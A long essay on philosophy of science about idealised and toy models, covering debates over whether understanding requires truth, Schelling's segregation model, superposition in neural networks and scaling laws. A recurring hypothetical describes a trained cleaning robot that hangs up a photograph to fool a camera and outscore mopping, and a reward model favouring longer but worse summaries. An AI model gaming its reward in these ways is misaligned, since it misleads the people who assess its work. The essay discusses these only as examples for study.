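Kareem Khalifa also co-wrote *Non-factive Understanding*, which reaches the opposite conclusion about the same gas. Doyle and colleagues list four benefits an explanation can have: it can make calculation easier, show what is irrelevant, explain the law and suggest new models. They argue that the virial derivation is not better overall. The virial derivation better shows why interactions make no difference in a thin gas, but the idealised derivation shows more clearly that they make none, because it reaches the law without them. Both derivations explain the law, but the idealised one makes calculation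 easier and has suggested more new models.

Their best example of a new model is liquid helium. Physicists who treat helium-4 as a quantum gas of non-interacting particles can predict that it will change into a new state at 3.3 K. Real helium becomes a superfluid at 2.17 K, so the model correctly predicts a new state but puts the temperature about 50 per cent too high. This is harder for Sullivan and Khalifa to explain than the thin gas, because "no interactions" is far from true of a liquid and does not approximate anything in it. They could reply that the prediction depends on something important the model gets right, which is that helium-4 atoms obey the quantum statistics that make such a state possible. If so, the false assumption still only made the calculation manageable.

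Doyle and colleagues also object that the virial derivation itself needs an idealisation. It treats the gas as infinitely large, with infinitely many molecules at a fixed density. This objection seems weaker. Enlarging a gas at a fixed density does not make the interactions matter less, so it must be the low density that removes them. The infinite size instead makes the effects of the walls negligible, and they very nearly are in a container with about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Sullivan and Khalifa can accept this because they ask only for approximate truth.

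Insa Lawler rejects premise (2) in a slightly different way. According to Ross's *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (2021), Lawler holds that scientists know their models are false and deliberately extract true information from them. On her view, the idealisation enables the understanding without being part of it. Potochnik replies that an idealisation does more than enable understanding, because it represents the world as being a certain way. A game theorist has to make an assumption about how strategies spread, and that assumption is false. This shows that the assumption is part of the model, but not that it is part of what the theorist understands. Lawler can say that the theorist discards the assumption once she has drawn her conclusion.

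### Whether the models are false

Premise (3) seems secure because an idealisation is by definition an assumption that its users know to be false, but Michael Strevens argues that taking idealisations literally misreads them. On his reading, setting the forces between molecules to zero in the ideal gas model correctly indicates that those forces make no difference to whether the gas law approximately holds.

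He defines making a difference more narrowly than causing something. In an example that Ross repeats, a baseball breaks a window while the players are shouting. Both the ball and the shouts make the molecules in the glass vibrate, but only the ball made a difference to whether the window broke. An explanation of the breakage can therefore assume that the players were silent.

On this reading, the assumption of no interactions conveys a truth in the 24.6-litre container. Whether it does so in the one-litre container depends on what the physicist wants to explain. The forces make no difference if she wants to explain why the pressure is between 20 and 30 atmospheres, but they do if she wants to explain why it is 22 and not 25.

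Many successful models are harder to interpret this way. Rice (2021) argues in *Understanding Realism* that scientists routinely distort factors they know make a difference, including interactions within fluids and magnets, drift and selection in biology, and the behaviour of buyers and sellers in economics. The cleaning model is another example. On Strevens's reading, its assumption that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action would mean that falling short of the best action makes no difference to whether robots fool the camera. This is false of a robot that never comes across the photograph. It might be true of a robot that searches very widely, but somebody would have to show that.

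James Nguyen goes further than Strevens and argues that toy models in general can be accurate. In *It's not a game* (2019), he rejects the idea that a model must be suitably similar to its target to represent it accurately. On his view, accuracy depends on how people interpret the model, and a toy model trades precision for generality. A model may distort features of its target without misrepresenting them.

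An underground map, for example, shows stations at equal distances along straight lines, but it does not mislead passengers, because they use it to find the order of the stations, not the distances between them. An engineer could read the length model the same way. Taken literally, the model implies that quality peaks at 200 words. She might take it to mean only that beyond some length, extra words keep raising the score while making the summaries worse. That claim is much less precise, but it may well be true of many real systems.

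A sufficiently generous interpretation would make any model accurate. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, is accurate if we interpret it as predicting only roughly where the planets will appear in the sky. To avoid this, users have to settle on an interpretation before they see which claims turn out to be true, and they need some reason to trust it. Nguyen's proposal therefore removes the puzzle about how a false model can be accurate but leaves most of the practical problem, because the engineer still needs evidence that her vaguer claim holds for the system she is working on.

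### How much truth is enough

Quasi-factivists can grant that idealised models are false and are part of scientific understanding. They deny that this shows understanding doesn't require truth, because understanding may still require its central claims to be true.

Kvanvig holds that understanding requires only the central claims to be true, but he admits that the line between central and peripheral claims is vague. Doyle and colleagues worry that this vagueness makes the view almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can call any inconvenient idealisation peripheral. In their example, the derivation fails without the assumption of no interactions, so that assumption is hardly peripheral.

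Other quasi-factivists, including John Greco and Moti Mizrahi, say that the idealisation is approximately true. Greco compares it to saying that it is three o'clock when it is really 3:01. Doyle and colleagues answer that nothing in a gas corresponds to the extra minute, because more than a few of the molecules interact. This answer seems too quick, since the interactions in the 24.6-litre container change the pressure by 0.4 per cent, which looks a lot like being a minute out. But Greco's comparison works only if we measure the assumption by its effect on the pressure, and the quasi-factivist is then saying much the same as Strevens. The comparison also doesn't cover every idealisation. As Ross observes, biologists assume infinite populations, and it is hard to see how any finite number could be approximately infinite.

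Mizrahi also argues that physicists understand gases better when they move from the ideal law to van der Waals's equation, which covers a wider range of pressures and temperatures and explains why real gases depart from the ideal law. Doyle and colleagues reply that this changes the subject, because van der Waals's equation is a different law, and a good explanation of one law need not be a good explanation of another, even a very similar one. Similarly, two patients whose symptoms differ only by a mild rash may have different diseases. This reply answers the objection if the subject is the ideal law, as in their example, but it is less convincing if the subject is the carbon dioxide in the one-litre container. A chemist who wants to understand that gas has good reason to prefer the equation that takes account of how its molecules behave.

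Rice accepts that many models distort their targets throughout, so nobody can separate the accurate parts from the false ones. He still thinks that understanding is factive. In his view, the truth it requires lies in what scientists come to believe by using the models, and philosophers have been wrong to look for it elsewhere. He especially has in mind what he calls modal information, which is about what would or could happen if things were different. Some of this information is only about how something could come about, but much of it is about how one thing depends on another. For example, the chemist with the small container can learn from the ideal gas law that warming the gas by 30 degrees would raise its pressure by about 2.5 atmospheres. This is close to the truth, even though the law misdescribes the gas.

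Rice also requires scientists to fit such information into the rest of what they know, so no model gives understanding by itself. One could classify his view as a rejection of premise (2), since he places the understanding in the scientist's beliefs and not in the model. He disagrees with Sullivan and Khalifa about where the truths come from. They hold that only the approximately true parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding. If a model that is distorted throughout can yield true information about dependence, then their third step fails for that model, unless some part of it turns out to be approximately true.

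Ross defends the strictest position, that only true beliefs make up a person's understanding. He begins with Elgin's example of a child who learns that humans descended from apes. This child understands evolution better than one who thinks that humans descended from butterflies, although strictly speaking humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Ross replies that the first child has also learned several truths, such as that humans have non-human ancestors and that they developed through gradual change.

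He offers two arguments that the understanding comes entirely from these truths. Suppose two children both believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks it happened gradually and the other thinks it happened overnight. The first understands evolution better, so understanding varies with the true beliefs even when the false belief is the same. Now suppose two children share all the relevant true beliefs, and one of them then accepts that humans descended from apes without learning anything true from it. It is hard to see how this improves her understanding.

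Ross treats idealised models in the same way. Crows on Mandarte Island in British Columbia break open whelks to eat by dropping them onto rocks from about five metres. A biologist's model shows that this height strikes a good balance between the energy the crow spends and the chance of breaking the shell. The model treats all flight as horizontal and assigns every crow the same metabolic rate. Readers still learn the truth about the five-metre drop, and Ross thinks they would even if they didn't notice that these assumptions are false. Greco disagrees about a similar case. He holds that a scientist who did not realise the ideal gas law was idealised would understand only the law and not the gases. Baumberger similarly requires users to have some idea of how a model departs from reality. Ross seems right about the crows, where the false assumptions do little harm. But a chemist who did not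 know what the ideal gas law leaves out would have no idea why her prediction for the one-litre container had failed.

His second argument is less secure if grasping a subject is an ability. Suppose two engineers have the same true beliefs about reward training, but only one has the length model. If someone asks what will happen to a system whose summaries already exceed the best length, she can work it out, but her colleague has no model to reason with. On Hills's account of understanding, she plausibly understands more even before anyone asks. Ross would say that she has only a capacity to increase her understanding, and that she doesn't increase it until she draws the conclusion. But this distinction assumes that understanding consists of beliefs, and philosophers who take it to be an ability deny that.

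### Which disagreements matter

In her recent *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik surveys the debate and finds credible positions on both sides. Everyone now accepts that idealisations are valuable to science and that understanding requires some kind of accuracy. She uses "veritism" for the view that explanation and understanding require truth or approximate truth. She does not claim to have refuted it, but proposes that philosophers stop treating it as the default. She argues that it leaves some familiar features of science unexplained: scientists keep idealised explanations when they have more realistic ones, they give several accounts of the same phenomenon, and their choice of idealisations reflects their interests.

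These features do not clearly count against veritism. Sullivan and Khalifa can say that scientists keep the simpler explanations because they are convenient. The explanations could vary because scientists ask different questions. In one of Potochnik's examples, western bluebirds displace mountain bluebirds from recently burned land. One biologist may ask why western bluebirds are so aggressive, and another why only some of them move in. These questions have different answers, and both could be entirely true.

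Part of the dispute is about what to count as part of the understanding. Everyone agrees that a physicist with the 24.6-litre container knows the molecules interact, reasons as if they didn't, and correctly concludes that the interactions hardly affect the pressure. Elgin calls the assumption a felicitous falsehood, Lawler calls it an aid, and Strevens takes it to convey a truth. Nothing the physicist could predict, explain or find out depends on which of them is right. Khalifa's two 2019 papers support this. Both use the same derivation of the gas law. As Sullivan and Khalifa note, he changed his mind about whether ease of calculation and making things noticeable have epistemic value, but he did not need to change his mind about the gas. Potochnik says she is indifferent to whether the label "quasi-factive" fits her view.

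Other disagreements would affect what scientists should do. One is whether it always helps to correct a false assumption about a factor that makes a difference. Potochnik reads Khalifa as committed to saying it does, but she thinks the correction can obscure the pattern someone needs to grasp. The answer affects whether researchers should spend their time making a simple model more realistic or studying it as it is.

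A second disagreement is about how much theory can establish without data. Sullivan and Khalifa discuss a theorem by the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, which shows that in perfect financial markets a firm's value does not depend on how much of its funding is debt. In such markets everyone is fully rational and has the same information, and nobody pays taxes or other trading costs. Economists use the theorem as a baseline. The value of real firms does depend on their debt, so something the theorem leaves out must be responsible. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that economists needed data to discover that debt affects the value of real firms. If the data had agreed with the theorem, it would have described firms realistically and could not have served as a contrast. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that defenders of idealisations must either rely on such data or hold the implausible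 view that theory alone can identify causes.

The researcher with the cleaning robot faces the same choice. Physicists can say when it is safe to ignore the forces between molecules because they have an equation that includes those forces, but she has no such equation for trained networks. If she accepted non-factivism, she would still have to find out how closely real robots resemble her perfect agent, because even on Potochnik's account a pattern gives understanding only of the phenomena that fit it.

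## Models that show what is possible

The researcher with the cleaning robot could claim only that a robot might come to hang up the photograph because doing so scores higher than mopping, without arguing that real robots resemble her perfect agent. Philosophers would call this a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, an account of how it does. The more modest claim is easier to defend, but it may be worth less because a great many things are possible.

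### Toy models with and without a theory

Reutlinger and colleagues use this distinction to work out what toy models are useful for. They start from Strevens's simple view that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it. Most theories of explanation have a veridicality condition, which requires explanatory assumptions to be true or approximately true. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some toy models meet this condition, though they seem not to, and give how-actually understanding. Others, they say, give only how-possibly understanding, which a scientist has when she grasps a how-possibly explanation.

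Much depends on whether a toy model is embedded, meaning built within a well-confirmed theory of its target. One embedded model contains only the sun and a single planet, and Newton's mechanics implies that the planet will move in an ellipse. Newton's theory also covers the other planets in the real solar system, so an astronomer can add Jupiter's pull, calculate how far the orbit shifts, and thereby show that the simple model is approximately true.

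An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. In Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's model of money, pairs of agents meet at random, pool their money and divide it at random. If one agent has 30 dollars, the other has 70 and the random fraction is 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. The agents have no preferences or plans, and the total amount of money never changes. After many meetings, the distribution of money has the same general shape as the distribution of incomes in many real economies. The model treats a trade like a collision between two gas molecules, but nobody has confirmed that the physics of gases applies to trade.

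Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways of defending a model's false assumptions, and doubt that any of them works for this one. The first is the astronomer's method of putting the missing factors back, which requires a theory. Strevens takes a false assumption to indicate that some factor makes no difference, but whether people stake all their money in each trade probably does affect incomes. Other philosophers take an idealised model to describe a disposition, meaning what a system would do if nothing interfered. However, many things interfere in a real economy, and economists have no general law for combining their influences, whereas physicists have one for adding forces. Reutlinger and colleagues conclude only that some autonomous models do not give how-actually understanding, and leave open that others might.

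Such models can still lead to better ones. When researchers changed the money model so that agents saved part of their money in each trade, it matched income data more closely. But accuracy can make a model harder to grasp. The sociologist Peter Hedström simulated unemployment among young people in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, basing their ages, marital status and other traits on demographic data. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp this model, and so doubt that anyone can use it to understand unemployment.

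### Schelling's model of segregation

The main example is a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two kinds of agents start at random positions on a grid like a checkerboard, with some squares empty. Each agent has up to eight neighbours and is content if at least 30 per cent of them are of its own kind, so an agent with eight neighbours needs three of its own kind. A discontented agent moves to an empty square where it would be content. After a few rounds the grid separates into large blocks of a single kind, although every agent would have been content in a minority.

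This happens because each move can cause others. Suppose three of an agent's eight neighbours are of its own kind, and one of the three moves away. Now only two of the remaining seven, or 28.6 per cent, are of its own kind, so the agent leaves too. Its departure may push others of its kind below the threshold. Its arrival elsewhere lowers the other kind's share of the new neighbourhood, so some agents of that kind may leave. Agents in a block of a single kind have no reason to move.

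Before Schelling, people thought it unlikely or even impossible that segregation could arise without strong discriminatory preferences. His model suggests that mild preferences could be enough.

Schelling's segregation model doesn't show why any particular city is segregated. It assumes that agents can move whenever they like, that income and education make no difference, and that the population starts out randomly mixed, which was never true of Chicago or Detroit. *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) cites surveys in which people preferred neighbourhoods where their own group was in the majority. Other researchers attribute segregation to housing discrimination. According to one specialist, Mark Fossett, the data needed to separate the effects of discrimination from those of preferences do not exist.

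Someone who had studied only Schelling's model would know not to infer strong prejudice from segregation alone. She would also have a reason to doubt that segregation would end if strong prejudice did, but she would not know why Chicago is segregated.

### Possible in what sense?

Verreault-Julien proposed a general form for such explanations in his thesis, *Understanding With Models* (2019). A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", and a how-possibly explanation has the form

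possibly (p because q)

In Schelling's case, "p because q" says that cities are segregated (p) because residents mildly prefer neighbours of their own kind (q). If this explanation is true, it is also possible, but it can be possible without being true. Verreault-Julien also requires p and q each to be possible in the same sense as the whole explanation.

Verreault-Julien argues that showing that something could cause an outcome requires different evidence from showing that it did. Researchers could have excellent evidence that mild preferences can segregate a city, and equally good evidence that something else segregated Chicago. Verreault-Julien therefore rejects an older view, which goes back to Carl Hempel, that a how-possibly explanation is an ordinary explanation that lacks evidence.

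His formula needs to specify the kind of possibility. Logical possibility excludes only contradictions, so it allows even Rudyard Kipling's absurd story in which the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!" Physical possibility excludes more. A solid uranium ball more than a kilometre wide is physically impossible because a chain reaction would start before it reached that size, but a gold ball that wide is possible even if none exists. Scientists are most often interested in causal possibility, which is whether a given kind of cause could produce the effect.

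All of these are objective. Something can also be possible in the sense that, for all we know, it is true. If Robin smoked and developed lung cancer, a friend might say that smoking may have caused it. This can be reasonable even if something else caused the cancer, because it depends on what the friend knows. In *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (2023), Verreault-Julien points out a paradox in treating such possibilities as valuable in themselves. The less we know, the more is possible in this sense, so ignorance would be a way of acquiring them.

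This sense also fits Schelling's model badly. There is already evidence that mild preferences do not cause segregation in real cities, but his result is still interesting because it is about what such preferences can do. The cleaning researcher is also making an objective claim. She wants to know what a robot trained on a flawed score could do, and she would not learn that from being unable to rule something out.

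Van Riel objects that many models cannot show what is possible because they describe impossible things. For example, physicists treat water as a collection of particles for some purposes and as a continuous fluid for others, and it cannot be both. Verreault-Julien answers that "possibly" applies to a claim about the world, and the model is only evidence for that claim. A biologist who assumes an infinite population, knowing that none could exist, may be claiming only that natural selection could spread a trait through a large population. Models can also be evidence that something is impossible. Someone who models a perpetual motion machine using the actual laws of physics can find out why it would stop.

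This answers the objection, but it relies on a model with impossible assumptions being good evidence about the world, and Verreault-Julien deliberately leaves open how it could be. The researcher in the cleaning example still needs a reason to think that a robot that could exist would fool the camera as her perfect agent does.

### Whether a credible model is evidence

The economist Robert Sugden suggests that a model can support claims about the world if it is credible. Several philosophers have adopted this as an account of how toy models show what is possible. A model is supposed to be credible in the same way as a realistic novel, which nobody has to believe but whose events fit together and follow plausibly from its setting.

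Sjölin Wirling objects in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that a story can be coherent and still be impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, for example, the police use people who can see the future to arrest others for crimes they have not yet committed. An early twentieth-century novel about the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, would have seemed credible to readers who did not know that physics had abandoned it. Philosophers who use imagination as a guide to possibility have the same problem, since people seem able to imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47.

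One reply is that models are credible in a stricter sense than novels, one that excludes anything impossible. Sjölin Wirling answers that our reason for thinking we can recognise credibility came from our experience with novels, so it would not apply to this stricter sense. Another reply is that the person judging the model must have the right background knowledge. But it is hard to say what knowledge Schelling's readers would need. They cannot rely on an established theory of segregation, because an autonomous model does not have one. Knowing the laws of nature is not enough, since almost any pattern of housing choices is consistent with them. A possibility also counts against a claim of necessity only if it is the right kind of possibility. For instance, showing that faster-than-light travel is possible in some very broad sense does not refute the claim that it is physically impossible.

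This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the model's credibility as a whole. Schelling's defenders can instead argue that its individual assumptions are credible. People notice who their neighbours are, some would rather not be heavily outnumbered, and unhappy residents often move. The model calculates what these ordinary observations produce in combination. The argument has a gap, because the calculation also assumes that everyone can afford to move. Verreault-Julien reports that the result holds under many changes to the assumptions but is sensitive to whether people's contentment ends abruptly at a threshold or varies smoothly.

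Roberto Fumagalli makes a more general objection in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* and *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022). He argues that studying a minimal model, roughly one that does not resemble anything real, cannot teach anyone about a real target unless they add information or presuppositions about that target. He says that philosophers who think people can learn about the world from such models have not explained what about the models makes this possible.

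We seem to learn nothing about cities from Schelling's grid alone, since the same rule could describe two kinds of particles that drift apart. But most evidence depends on additional information. A doctor learns nothing about a patient from a reading of 39 degrees unless she knows that the thermometer was in the patient's mouth. A model is still informative if it adds something to what people already know, and Schelling's did. People knew that many residents prefer not to be outnumbered, but they still thought that segregation required strong prejudice. The model showed that the milder preference could be enough.

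In *Not-so-minimal Models*, Casini takes a middle position, arguing that minimal models can even explain how real economic phenomena come about, as long as they are externally valid, meaning that their conclusions hold outside the model. He thinks external validity depends on whether the modeller built the model on the right principles, and he supports this view with two simulations of asset prices. Fumagalli could accept much of this, since someone who knows that a model is externally valid already has information about its target.

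### When a real tendency explains nothing

Reutlinger and colleagues treat how-possibly explanations as explanations that fail the veridicality condition. Verreault-Julien argues in his 2023 paper that an explanation can meet this condition and still be only a how-possibly explanation.

Verreault-Julien starts from Nguyen's interpretation of Schelling's model, in which the model shows only that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation. Nguyen holds that this is true of real cities, even where other factors override the susceptibility, and thinks it plausible that the model gives a how-actually explanation. Verreault-Julien accepts that preferences have this disposition but denies that the disposition explains why cities are segregated.

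Suppose a fragile mug is packed well enough to survive ordinary knocks, but someone smashes the parcel with enormous force. The mug breaks, but Verreault-Julien would not say that it broke because it was fragile. Similarly, mild preferences may be able to segregate cities, and cities are in fact segregated, without the preferences being the reason. The statements on both sides of "because" are true, so the veridicality condition is met, but the explanatory link between them is only possible.

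To test whether cities are segregated because people have mild preferences, Verreault-Julien asks whether they would still be segregated without those preferences, and he thinks the evidence suggests that they would. This test can give the wrong answer when several causes are each sufficient. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the window would still have broken if one had missed, but it would be odd to conclude that neither stone broke it. Mild preferences and discrimination might each be sufficient for segregation in the same way. Verreault-Julien recognises this possibility, and his more cautious conclusion, that nobody is in a position to establish the how-actually explanation, avoids the problem.

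The same gap could appear in the cleaning case even if a real robot hung up a photograph and this scored higher than mopping. The robot might have learned from videos of people decorating their homes, and might have hung up the photograph whatever the score. The researcher's model would then describe a real hazard without explaining what this robot did.

### Superposition in neural networks

A model of how networks store information shows how researchers can move from "possibly" towards "actually". A network represents its input as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French, and researchers often picture each feature as a direction in this space. A space of m dimensions can have only m directions at right angles to each other, so if a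 network represents more than m features, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how superposition could work. Some models of training are based on a more general mathematical theory, but the one in this paper has no well-confirmed theory of trained networks behind it, so it is an autonomous toy model.

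For example, suppose a network has to store five features, A to E, in a plane. It gives each feature an arrow of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbouring arrows. To store an input, it adds up the arrows of the active features. To read a feature back, it multiplies the length of the total by the cosine of the angle between the total and that feature's arrow. It then subtracts a threshold of 0.31 and replaces any negative result with zero.

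| Active features | Readings of A, B, C, D, E | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B, 72° apart | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C, 144° apart | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, 0.31 leaks into each of its neighbours, B and E, and the threshold removes it. A comes out too weak, at 0.69, but it is correctly the only feature in the output. When A and B are active together, both come out perfectly. When A and C are active together, both are lost, and the network outputs B, which is not active. If all five features are active, their arrows cancel out and the network outputs nothing.

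The scheme is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The squared error, summed over the five features, then averages about 0.006. A network that stored two features at right angles and always guessed the average value for the other three would have an error of about 0.03, five times as much. If each feature were active half the time, the five-arrow scheme would do worse, with an error of 1.47 compared with 0.75 for the two-feature network.

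This is a how-possibly explanation of how a network could keep track of more features than it has dimensions. Sjölin Wirling's objection applies less to it than to Schelling's model, because researchers can train small, real networks on data of this kind and see whether they learn overlapping arrows, rather than relying only on a credible story. But these networks are far simpler than the language models behind chatbots, and those models might store information in some other way.

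Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in language models themselves and asked whether it could explain why the models' loss falls as a power of their size. They began with small networks that compressed a long list of features into a few dimensions and then tried to recover it. One set of experiments used 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Some features appeared much more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by adding a term to the training that either pushed each feature's arrow towards length 1, which produced strong superposition, or shrank the arrows, which produced weak superposition.

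With weak superposition, the networks stored the most common features and ignored the rest. If a network stores the k most common features perfectly, its loss is

L = (4/3) × (p(k+1) + p(k+2) + … + p(n))

where p(i) is how often the i-th most common feature appears, n is the number of features, and 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. How quickly the loss falls as the network gets wider then depends on the data. If p(i) is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores one feature per dimension, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1).

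With strong superposition, the networks stored all the features and the loss came mostly from leakage, as in the plane. Geometry limits how small the leakage can be. Among ν arrows of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

or more, where the overlap is the size of the cosine of the angle between them. For five arrows in a plane this is 0.61, and the largest overlap in the example above is 0.81. When there are far more arrows than dimensions, the limit is close to 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the overlap, so it should be proportional to 1/m, and doubling the number of dimensions should halve it. Liu and colleagues found roughly this in their small networks for a wide range of feature frequencies, although the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the rest.

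They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They counted each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, and measured the overlaps between the arrows that the networks use for tokens when producing output. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m. To compare losses, they fitted the formula

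L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on the network's size. The toy model predicts that a is 1. They found 0.91 ± 0.04, and figures for another series of networks, Chinchilla, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

These results are strong evidence that language models store tokens in superposition. The models have more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the arrows have to overlap unless the network leaves most of its vocabulary unrepresented, and the measurements indicate that it does not. The evidence is weaker for more abstract features, such as whether a text is in French, because the study measured only tokens. The match with 1/m is also little evidence of how training arranges the arrows, because arrows pointing in random directions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m too.

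Whether superposition causes the loss to fall in this way is more doubtful. Both estimates of a are about two error margins below 1. Liu and colleagues also mention another toy model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, in which many parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out. They argue that it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Their own model leaves out the layers in which a language model does most of its processing. Wider networks usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement could come from the extra layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two sources of loss are roughly balanced, but they admit that they do not know how loss depends on the number of layers. They also do not know why language models have strong superposition without the special term in their training.

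Verreault-Julien's question here is whether the loss would still have fallen in the same way without superposition. Liu and colleagues could answer it for their small networks because they changed the amount of superposition while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, and stronger superposition gave a lower loss. They did not do this with language models. They point to nGPT, a design that keeps arrows at length 1 and that trains faster and performs better, but nGPT also constrains the network's internal states, so superposition may not be the reason. A better test would be to train language models of several widths, varying only the term that controls superposition at each width, and compare how quickly their losses fall.

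## Models of a kind and models of a case

Liu and colleagues used their formula for loss to describe particular families of language models, whereas Schelling never applied his checkerboard model to a particular city and did not intend to. Philosophers often call both kinds of model "general", but Elliott-Graves argues in *What are General Models About?* that the word covers two different uses.

A scientist uses a model generally when she applies it to many particular targets. She uses it generically when she applies it to a kind of phenomenon, such as segregation, rather than to any particular instance. Elliott-Graves compares a generic target to the cola that someone asks for when any brand will do. A model can also have just one particular target, as a scale model of San Francisco Bay does.

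These terms classify uses of models, and one model can have several uses. Physicists developed the Ising model to study how a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. They can use it generically, to study abrupt changes of state in the abstract, and generally, because it describes such changes in many materials, including boiling water. A few physicists have compared a segregated city to a liquid that has frozen. Elliott-Graves finds the comparison interesting but sees no reason to expect the Ising model to predict anything about actual cities. The model can safely leave out the differences between materials, but differences between cities often affect who lives where.

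### Applying widely and applying well

Her main example of general use is the logistic growth model in ecology:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of organisms in a population, g is the growth rate when the population is small, and K is the largest population the environment can support. In *What is the Target of a Generalized Model?* (2013), Elliott-Graves points out that ecologists use this model to learn about populations as different as Vancouver Island marmots and Canadian horseweed.

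Suppose a valley can support 200 marmots (K) and g is 0.1 per year. A population of 20 then grows at a rate of 1.8 marmots a year, a population of 100 at 5 a year, and a population of 190 at about 1 a year. An ecologist studying horseweed would keep the equation but measure new values of g and K. Pearl and Reed fitted the same curve to the human populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, and to fruit flies in a laboratory.

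Elliott-Graves argues that the more targets a model applies to, the less well it tends to apply to each, because scientists have to leave out whatever is peculiar to particular ones. The exponential growth model, dN/dt = gN, applies to every population, since every population has a growth rate, but it applies well only to bacteria in a laboratory, and only for a while. If a valley starts with 20 marmots, the exponential model predicts almost 3,000 after fifty years, while the logistic model predicts 189.

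The logistic model also leaves things out, such as predators. If eagles took six marmots a year, the population would die out whatever its starting size, because it can never grow by more than five a year. An ecologist could add a term for the eagles, but the new equation would be no use to someone studying horseweed.

### What a general model is about

Michael Weisberg, whose account of targets Elliott-Graves criticises, holds that a general model of sexual reproduction is about "sex itself" rather than about kangaroos or fungi. Nothing in the world is sex itself, so he gives the model a generalised target, made up of the features that all instances of sexual reproduction share.

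Elliott-Graves thinks this misdescribes both uses. If biologists want to learn about kangaroos, fungi and Tasmanian devils, the generalised target is only shorthand for those particular targets. And a scientist who uses a model generically need not start from shared features. Schelling made up a mechanism to show his students, rather than collecting examples of segregated cities and looking for what they had in common.

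*The epistemic benefits of generalisation in modelling I* (Lehtinen 2021) gives a reason to keep generalised targets. For Lehtinen, a target is a selection of properties that the modeller wants to account for. Economists who study monopolistic competition, where firms sell similar but distinct products, may want to account only for what the market for shampoo shares with the market for ice-hockey sticks. Stating these shared properties shows readers what the model does not try to explain, even if the target does not exist apart from the real markets. Lehtinen says that such a model applies "generically" to each market, though Elliott-Graves would count this as general use.

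Weisberg also recognises modelling without a specific target. Biologists can model a species with three sexes, and physicists can model a perpetual motion machine. He says the targets of such hypothetical models are "nothing at all" or, with more nuance, possibilities. He has a separate category for models that people study for their own sake, such as grids of cells that change colour by fixed rules.

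In *Representing Non-actual Targets?*, Verreault-Julien (2022) replies that many hypothetical models have actual targets. Patent examiners who understand why a perpetual motion machine would fail use this knowledge to reject real designs. Biologists use the Hawk–Dove model, a game between aggressive and peaceful strategies, to explain why real animals of the same species rarely use their most dangerous weapons on each other. A model can describe something imaginary and still have a real target, just as Orwell described talking pigs to write about Soviet communism.

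This works well for the animals, because their restraint already exists and needs explaining. It is harder to apply to a model of fully automated AI research, since no such research exists yet. We may still learn from the model what present research could turn into.

### Two ways to misuse a model

Elliott-Graves identifies two errors that are more likely when people confuse general with generic use. One is to overgeneralise a general model. The early success of the logistic model led some of its supporters, chiefly Pearl, to claim that it described a general law of population growth. Ecologists have since found many exceptions. Someone who takes her target to be population growth itself may regard eagles as a mere detail and expect the model to work equally well everywhere.

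The other error is to treat a generic model's possible explanation as the actual one. Weisberg compared a map of Philadelphia with the output of Schelling's model and noted that in both, 75 per cent of neighbours were of the same race. Elliott-Graves objects that researchers would have to rule out other causes, such as deliberate government policies, before concluding that the model explains Philadelphia's segregation. She thinks the mistake would also do harm, because it would suggest that segregation was nobody's fault.

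Overgeneralisation is usually easier to discover than a wrong explanation. An ecologist who relies too much on the logistic model will see her mistake when she counts the marmots. But a generic model can fit the facts well and still give the wrong explanation, so someone who checks only the fit will become more confident in that explanation.

### Scaling laws as general models

Machine-learning researchers use scaling laws much as ecologists use the logistic equation. A scaling law is a formula for how a network's loss falls as developers add parameters, training data or computing power. The best-known one comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

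L = E + a/P^α + b/D^β

P is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain however large P and D became. The other constants depend on the networks' design and the data, so researchers keep the form of the equation and fit new constants to each family of networks.

Even for a single family, the constants can be hard to get right. DeepMind trained a network called Chinchilla to test the conclusions of its paper on scaling. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from a chart in that paper and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly.

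| | Fit of 2022 | Corrected fit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| a, α | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
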